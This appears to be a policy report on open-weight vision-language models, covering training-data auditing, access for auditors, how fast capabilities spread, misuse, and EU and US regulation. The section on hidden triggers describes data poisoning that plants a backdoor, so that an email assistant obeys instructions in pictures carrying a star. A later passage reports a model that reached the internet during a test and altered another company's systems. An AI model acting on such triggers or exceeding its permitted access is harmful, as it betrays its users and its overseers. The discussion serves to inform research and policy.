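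### Why the weights would not have revealed them

A model's weights do not contain a list of its training pictures. Researchers have tried to work out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given picture, which is called membership inference. They look at the model's confidence, which is sometimes higher for material in its training data.

In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on a LLaVA-type model whose vision encoder was trained on the English part of LAION-5B. All the model's training pictures were public, so they knew which ones it had processed. For each training stage, they took 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 similar pictures from outside the data, and measured how often a method scored a random training picture higher than a random outside one. The methods did so between 41% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.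 At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best method found only 7.8% of the training pictures.

Earlier studies had reported success rates of up to 82% on the same measure, but the pictures they used probably explain those results. In one common test, the outside pictures were newer than the training pictures, and Miyamoto and colleagues could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time without consulting the VLM. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a small image classifier beat most leading methods on such tests without access to a VLM's output.

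Miyamoto and colleagues used only the probabilities in the model's output, so a method that uses the weights and gradients might do better. But any membership test has to run the model on the picture itself, which in this case is illegal for most people to possess, whereas Thiel could search billions of entries for matching fingerprints. The test could also confirm a suspicion only about a picture the auditor already had.

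Publishing weights alone would therefore not have led to the discovery in LAION-5B, or to the discovery of less serious faults such as the 247 unsafe examples that Zong and colleagues found in LLaVA's published data. Similar faults in the unpublished data behind CLIP or Qwen3 could go unnoticed.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also plant examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Suppose someone publishes thousands of pictures with a small green star in the corner, paired with text that teaches a model to obey any instruction in such a picture. If the woman's email assistant runs on a VLM trained on these pictures, it might behave normally until a stranger sends it a picture with the star. Researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor.

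Casper and colleagues report that black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, because an auditor is unlikely to try the triggering input by chance. With the weights, an auditor can change the model's internal values and look for changes that produce bad behaviour, without knowing which input would trigger it. Casper and colleagues consider this promising but still under development.

The other methods in this section help less, because the auditor must first know what to look for. The logit lens might show that the model has detected a star, but a model with no trigger would detect it too. A developer who publishes weights that look clean therefore hasn't shown that they contain no trigger.

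Investigators can also search the training data, though a few thousand poisoned examples are easy to miss among billions. LAION-5B was also vulnerable because it contains links rather than pictures, so anyone who gained control of a linked website could replace the picture there. After a 2023 study of such attacks, LAION computed a hash for every picture so that users could detect replacements. LAION later used the same hashes to find the abuse images.

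### From small open models to large closed ones

Researchers who study open models often hope to learn about closed ones too. Neo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to very different designs or to harder tasks such as reasoning, and the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL supports that caution.

The results on safety verdicts are more consistent. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the same three steps in eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including the recent Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. In those two newer models, too, most of the missed hazards were ones the model had perceived. This makes it more likely that other VLMs work similarly. But the largest closed models may have had much more safety training, and only someone with access to their internal values could run the same experiment.

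### Letting selected researchers in

A developer can give researchers that access without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a service that runs an auditor's analyses on the model and returns the results, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The auditor could first write and test the analyses on a mock model. Such a service is difficult to design because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

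Auditors could also work inside the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors, who also handle secrets, already work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could keep the risk of a leak no higher than the risk from the developer's own employees.

Recent examples of early access have been narrower than this. Anthropic's Project Glasswing in 2026 was meant to help organisations prepare their defences, not to let them examine the model's internals. The outside tests of Inkling that year seem to have mostly examined its behaviour. Thinking Machines' proposal for staged release would go further by giving vetted researchers access to weights and internal values.

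A well-designed service could let researchers read and replace a model's internal values without giving them a copy of the model. That would be enough for many of the experiments described here, including those by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues. An investigation like Thiel's would also require access to the training data.

The developer would still choose the researchers and decide what they may run. Casper and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it, whereas a researcher with a downloaded model needs nobody's permission.

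## Does restricting one model keep its abilities out of reach?

Withholding the weights of a VLM that its developer judges too dangerous to publish protects people only while nobody else offers the same abilities. Critics of withholding argue that somebody soon will, because image encoders, strong language models and the method for combining them are all public. They are largely right about basic vision, which outsiders have repeatedly added to language models released without it. Difficult reasoning about images is harder to reproduce because it depends heavily on the language model.

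### What an encoder cannot supply

Measurements in *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) help to separate the two. The team, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, joined the same small encoder (0.3 billion parameters) to several language models and trained the combinations in much the same way. The scores are averages over seven tests of reasoning about pictures, most of them mathematical.

| Language model joined to the encoder | Average score (%) |
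|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 33.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 50.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 57.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 60.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 62.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion used per token) | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion (4 billion used per token) | 56.0 |
| For comparison: GPT-5, a closed model | 74.1 |

All the open models started with the same encoder, so most of the difference between the scores of 33.8 and 62.0 must come from the language model. Larger language models generally scored higher, but the gains shrink as the models grow, and gpt-oss scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B, possibly because gpt-oss uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

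A developer who publishes a language model but withholds the VLM built from it is therefore withholding very little. If the developer also keeps the language model private, outsiders can't make up for its absence with a better encoder. They have to wait until someone publishes an equally strong language model.

### Text-only models that outsiders taught to see

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as a text-only model. By the end of the month, the InternVL team had published a version that takes images. It scored 72.6% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about pictures in 30 subjects. OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5 nano got the same score, and GPT-5 scored 81.8%. A developer who tests a text-only model before releasing it should assume that someone will attach an image encoder and test that version too.

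The InternVL team updated all the model's parameters, not just a connector, on about 116 million examples, then used another 56 million for instruction tuning. People outside Z.ai tried a much cheaper method on its text-only model, GLM-5.2.

Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* describes how the company connected the encoder from Kimi K2.6, another Chinese open-weight model, to GLM-5.2. Baseten froze both and trained only a two-layer connector with 50 million parameters, using 66,000 images with simple questions and answers. The loss fell sharply after about 900 steps, when the connector had apparently learned to produce vectors that GLM-5.2 could use.

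The model could now answer questions about pictures, but it no longer reasoned before answering. Baseten then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and still changed only the connector. The model never reasoned in the first four batches of 512 examples. It reasoned once in the fifth, and training on that one example made reasoning more common. The finished model scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and Baseten says this score is level with that of the closed model Claude Haiku 4.5.

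Others soon copied the method. A developer called a480 credits Baseten in *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4*, which describes a 40-million-parameter connector trained on 100,000 examples for the text-only DeepSeek V4 Flash. The developer wanted a cheap model for browser agents that could interpret screenshots, but warns that the result is still poor at reading small text and finding on-screen controls.

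Scores on MMMU show the price of the shortcut. The results for the two quick additions come from *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* and umans-ai's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision*.

| Model | How its developers added vision | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with Gemma 4's encoder | Connector for a frozen language model | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with Kimi K3's encoder | Cross-attention for a frozen language model | 54.6 |
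| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Large-scale training | 58.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion | Large-scale training | 59.0 |
| InternVL3.5 built on gpt-oss | Large-scale training | 72.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 241 billion | Large-scale training | 77.7 |

The teams ran the test in different ways, so small differences in score mean little. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters and a quickly trained adapter, did worse than a thoroughly trained model with about 2 billion. Even a strong language model can't reason well about details that the encoder and connector fail to pass on. Adding vision quickly therefore produces a capable model that misses visual detail. Improving its vision takes tens of millions of examples, which an academic laboratory can manage but a lone amateur probably can't.

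### Llama 3.2 Vision and the European Union

Meta published Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024, but its *Use Policy* gives people who live in the EU, and companies based mainly there, no rights to the multimodal models. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded at the time that access from the EU was also blocked on the Hugging Face download pages. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes the exclusion to concerns about European data protection law. The exclusion tests whether a licence can keep an ability away from a large population, even though Meta wasn't trying to prevent misuse.

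Even as written, the exclusion was narrow. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may have its EU staff develop products with the model and sell them to EU customers. An EU resident employed directly by a company outside the EU may use the model for work but not for private projects. So a Paris start-up could not build products on Llama 3.2 Vision, although people in Paris could use products that others had built on it.

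Meta can do little to enforce the rest. It says it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out, so it would not notice a forbidden copy running on a private computer. Özcan and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licences prohibited military use.

EU developers also had substitutes. Earlier the same month, Mistral had published Pixtral 12B, an open-weight VLM about the same size as the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision. The restriction did not cover Meta's text-only models, so a European developer could also take Llama 3.1 and attach a vision encoder. This was no longer possible with Llama 4, because every version takes images and the same clause therefore withheld the language model too.

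The exclusion probably had the most effect on companies that have lawyers review licences. They lost access to one product and could use similar ones instead. But Llama 3.2 Vision was never far ahead of its open rivals, so the episode isn't evidence of what would happen if a developer withheld a model that had no equal.

### What anyone could download in late 2026

DeepSeek released its own version of V4 Flash with vision in August 2026, after outsiders had made theirs. In its announcement, DeepSeek says the experimental model, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, matches the original on text and comes close to the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of agents that work with images. The weights are on DeepSeek's Hugging Face page under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including for profit.

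V4-Flash-Vision-Exp lasted about a month on DeepSeek's own service. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) replaced it with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and built-in vision. DeepSeek has since published an October version of V4.1-Flash, also under the MIT licence. But V4-Flash-Vision-Exp remained in use outside the service. In October, vLLM, a project that makes software for serving models, was still updating its guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*. Split across two graphics processors, the model takes up about 75 gigabytes of memory on each. An ordinary laptop can't run it, but a small company could easily rent the hardware.

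Baseten counts Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax among the leading open models that already accept images. Other VLM developers, including Ai2, also build on Qwen.

American companies use these models too. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports some of the investigation's figures. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

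Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely such models are used. Much of this work involves text, so the investigation is better evidence of demand for open-weight models in general than for vision-language models.

The supply of open Chinese models may not last. The chairs report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such a change wouldn't affect the models people already have, but a withheld American model would go longer without an open equivalent.

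### How far open models trail closed ones

In August 2025 the largest InternVL3.5 model scored about the same as GPT-5, released that month, on general vision tests (74.1 against 74.0), but lower on visual reasoning (67.1 against 74.3). On a narrower set of seven reasoning tests, it beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, both from February 2025, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released in March. These results suggest a lag of several months in reasoning and almost none in ordinary visual tasks. The InternVL team compiled the scores itself, taking some from other teams' reports.

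Comparisons from 2026 are patchier. DeepSeek's claim about Opus 4.8 covers only agent tasks. Molmo 3 beat GPT-6 Astra at most of the spatial skills Ai2 had trained it for, but that is weak evidence about reasoning. The evidence on language models is better, and it is relevant because a VLM's reasoning depends on its language model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

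The House chairs give a more recent example from cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairs conclude that nobody can safely assume a six-month American lead in this field, though their example implies a five-month lead.

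The best available estimate is that withholding a leading model keeps its abilities out of others' reach for five months. In that time, the organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in their software. That may be long enough for a browser company, which can send a repair to all its users in days, but not for a hospital that runs the same old equipment for years.

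The lag also depends on how much other developers can gain by training on closed models' outputs. According to the chairs, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and had trained their own models on them. LLaVA's developers had openly done something similar on a small scale when they used GPT-4 to write their training data. If outputs are an important source of the followers' progress, keeping the weights private is not enough, and better detection of mass copying might lengthen the lag. The reported finding doesn't establish how much of the progress came from copying.

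### What sight adds to misuse

The man who wants his former partner's address needs only a VLM that can read a street sign and recognise a style of building. Open models read text in pictures very well. In the InternVL team's comparison, the largest InternVL3.5 model scored 90.7 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and GPT-5 scored 80.7. OCRBench doesn't measure how often a user would find the right house.

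The best-known documented examples of this skill involve a closed model. In April 2025, soon after OpenAI released o3, people began posting photographs whose locations the model had identified, sometimes from very few clues. Withholding the weights did not keep this ability from the public, but it did let OpenAI refuse requests and watch for people who repeatedly tried to locate private individuals, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

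A model's usefulness for surveillance depends on whether it can tell who is in a picture. Baseten's version of GLM-5.2 identified a photograph of Stephen Hawking 26% of the time, although his name appears nowhere in the data used to add vision. Its other common answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer, so it recognised a famous physicist but often not which one. This is poor performance for a surveillance system, especially since Hawking is one of the most photographed scientists in history. The test doesn't suggest that the model could name a stranger at a protest. But it confirms what LLaVA's recognition of Elon Musk had suggested, that some ability to recognise people comes with the components these models are built from.

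Governments that want to watch people have reasons to prefer open weights. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently from China, that were using ChatGPT to work on a suspected tool for monitoring protests through social media. The tool seemed to run on one of Meta's Llama models. It analysed posts and comments, so the case is evidence about open language models more than about vision models.

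The evidence on physical tasks is also mostly about text. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, adding that he wanted to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration shows that the model no longer refused, but not that the instructions would work or that a photograph of a failed experiment would have improved them.

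Tests of physical understanding give mixed results. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, InternVL3.5 scored 69.5 and GPT-5 scored 37.5. On ERQA, which tests the reasoning a robot needs, InternVL3.5 scored 46.8 and GPT-5 scored 65.7. An open model may therefore describe a workshop accurately and still give bad advice about what to do next.

Open VLMs are most clearly useful to criminals for operating screens, because a program that can use a browser can fill in forms or run fake accounts without a person at the keyboard. The largest InternVL3.5 model found the right control on a screen 92.9% of the time in ScreenSpot-v2, but scored only 53.2% on the harder OSWorld-G. Developers are also adapting the cheap attachment method for operating screens. The project *fable glm vision* reproduced Baseten's work to train GLM-5.2 to turn screenshots into click coordinates.

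The House chairs, citing public reports, say that in September and October 2026 someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea using an open-source hacking tool powered by an open DeepSeek model. Hacking tools mostly work through typed commands, so image input may have played no part. For now, the case for treating open VLMs as more dangerous than open language models rests mainly on what they can do in tests.

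### The EU AI Act and open models

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose AI models four basic duties: to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Meta's licence for its VLMs should not, because it excludes everyone in the EU.

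The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including with attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

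DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, so by this estimate it would need about 128 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Adding vision hardly changes the total. The largest InternVL3.5 model uses 28 billion parameters per token, and its two main rounds of visual training used about 380 billion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, or 0.6% of the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also treat a company that modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Attaching an encoder to another developer's language model would normally take far less than that.

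The exemption spares small teams like LLaVA's documentation work they might not be able to manage, and their publications often contain more than the required documentation anyway. The Act still requires a summary of the training data, which is the duty that matters most to outside auditors because weights alone don't reveal that data. A summary is much less than Thiel needed to search LAION-5B, but it might help an auditor decide where to look.

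The threshold works poorly for VLMs, because a model trained with a small fraction of 10²⁵ operations can recognise faces or help to locate a house. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the danger. Once the weights are public, the duties apply only to the developer. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that misuse of a released model is hard to monitor, and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on their models.

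### The American review that leaves out open weights

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models. Few details are public, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, after some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models.

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open weights but wants the review to cover them. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it makes little sense to review the first model and exempt the second, since both could do the same damage in ordinary use.

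Reviewing an open model's safeguards is useful because most people run the model as its developer published it. The woman with the email assistant, for example, would benefit if reviewers found a way to hijack it before release. Opponents reply that such review is pointless because attackers will remove the safeguards. That is a good reason not to rely on refusals, but it is a weak argument against review, since reviewers can also test a version without refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

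MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a review, so that the review has consequences. Critics answer that copies of published weights spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding Americans would obey a ban. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. He compares a ban to gun control, which doesn't have to stop every criminal to be worthwhile.

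How well a ban works depends on the size of the model. Running V4-Flash-Vision-Exp takes about 150 gigabytes of graphics memory, so most people would have to rent the hardware. The smaller version of Molmo 3 runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes. A ban could make it considerably harder to use a very large model, but it would hardly affect the use of small VLMs, which are enough for stalking. It would also be most effective before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

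MacCarthy relies on negotiation for Chinese models. He thinks the United States would have more influence over Chinese developers if it required every model on its market to pass the same review. This requirement would give China a reason to cooperate only if its companies value American users, but the House investigation found that users such as Airbnb and DoorDash pay those companies nothing.

### The House chairs' proposals

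Garbarino and Moolenaar worry more about dependence than misuse. They compare Chinese AI models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models may be harder to trace than equipment, since anyone can alter and rename them. DoorDash told investigators that one of its models would take six months to replace.

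Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main proposals among the report's 12 recommendations:

- an American programme to develop open-weight models
- a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the components of a product
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

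The first proposal has support elsewhere in Congress. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More American models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones, but would also give malicious users more models to download. If the US treats open models as a contest with China, it may also be reluctant to delay a release for safety tests.

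The bill of materials would be especially informative for VLMs because their parts come from many places. Ai2 is American, but Molmo 3 starts from Alibaba's Qwen3. Baseten's model joins a Chinese language model to a Chinese encoder, which Baseten says began as Google's SigLIP. A rule against Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers Molmo 3. Covering it would exclude one of the few recent VLMs whose developer has promised to publish the training data, but exempting it could let a hidden fault in Qwen3 enter a federal system through an American model.

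The argument for barring Chinese models from sensitive places is serious. The chairs warn that these models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and researchers have no reliable way to find hidden triggers. American models present the same problem, so the argument depends on how much more one distrusts a Chinese developer than an American one. Running a model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk that data will reach China but doesn't remove a hidden trigger.

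Chinese critics see the investigation as political. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, industry experts say the investigation reflects American fear of losing technological dominance and will raise costs for companies and consumers. The experts have an obvious interest, but their point about costs agrees with the chairs' own finding that no American open model yet offers the same combination of price and performance.

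According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials have also discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure would cost little and leave the choice to companies and their customers, but nobody could judge from a model's nationality whether it was safe. The requirement also wouldn't apply to private individuals like the man with the photograph.
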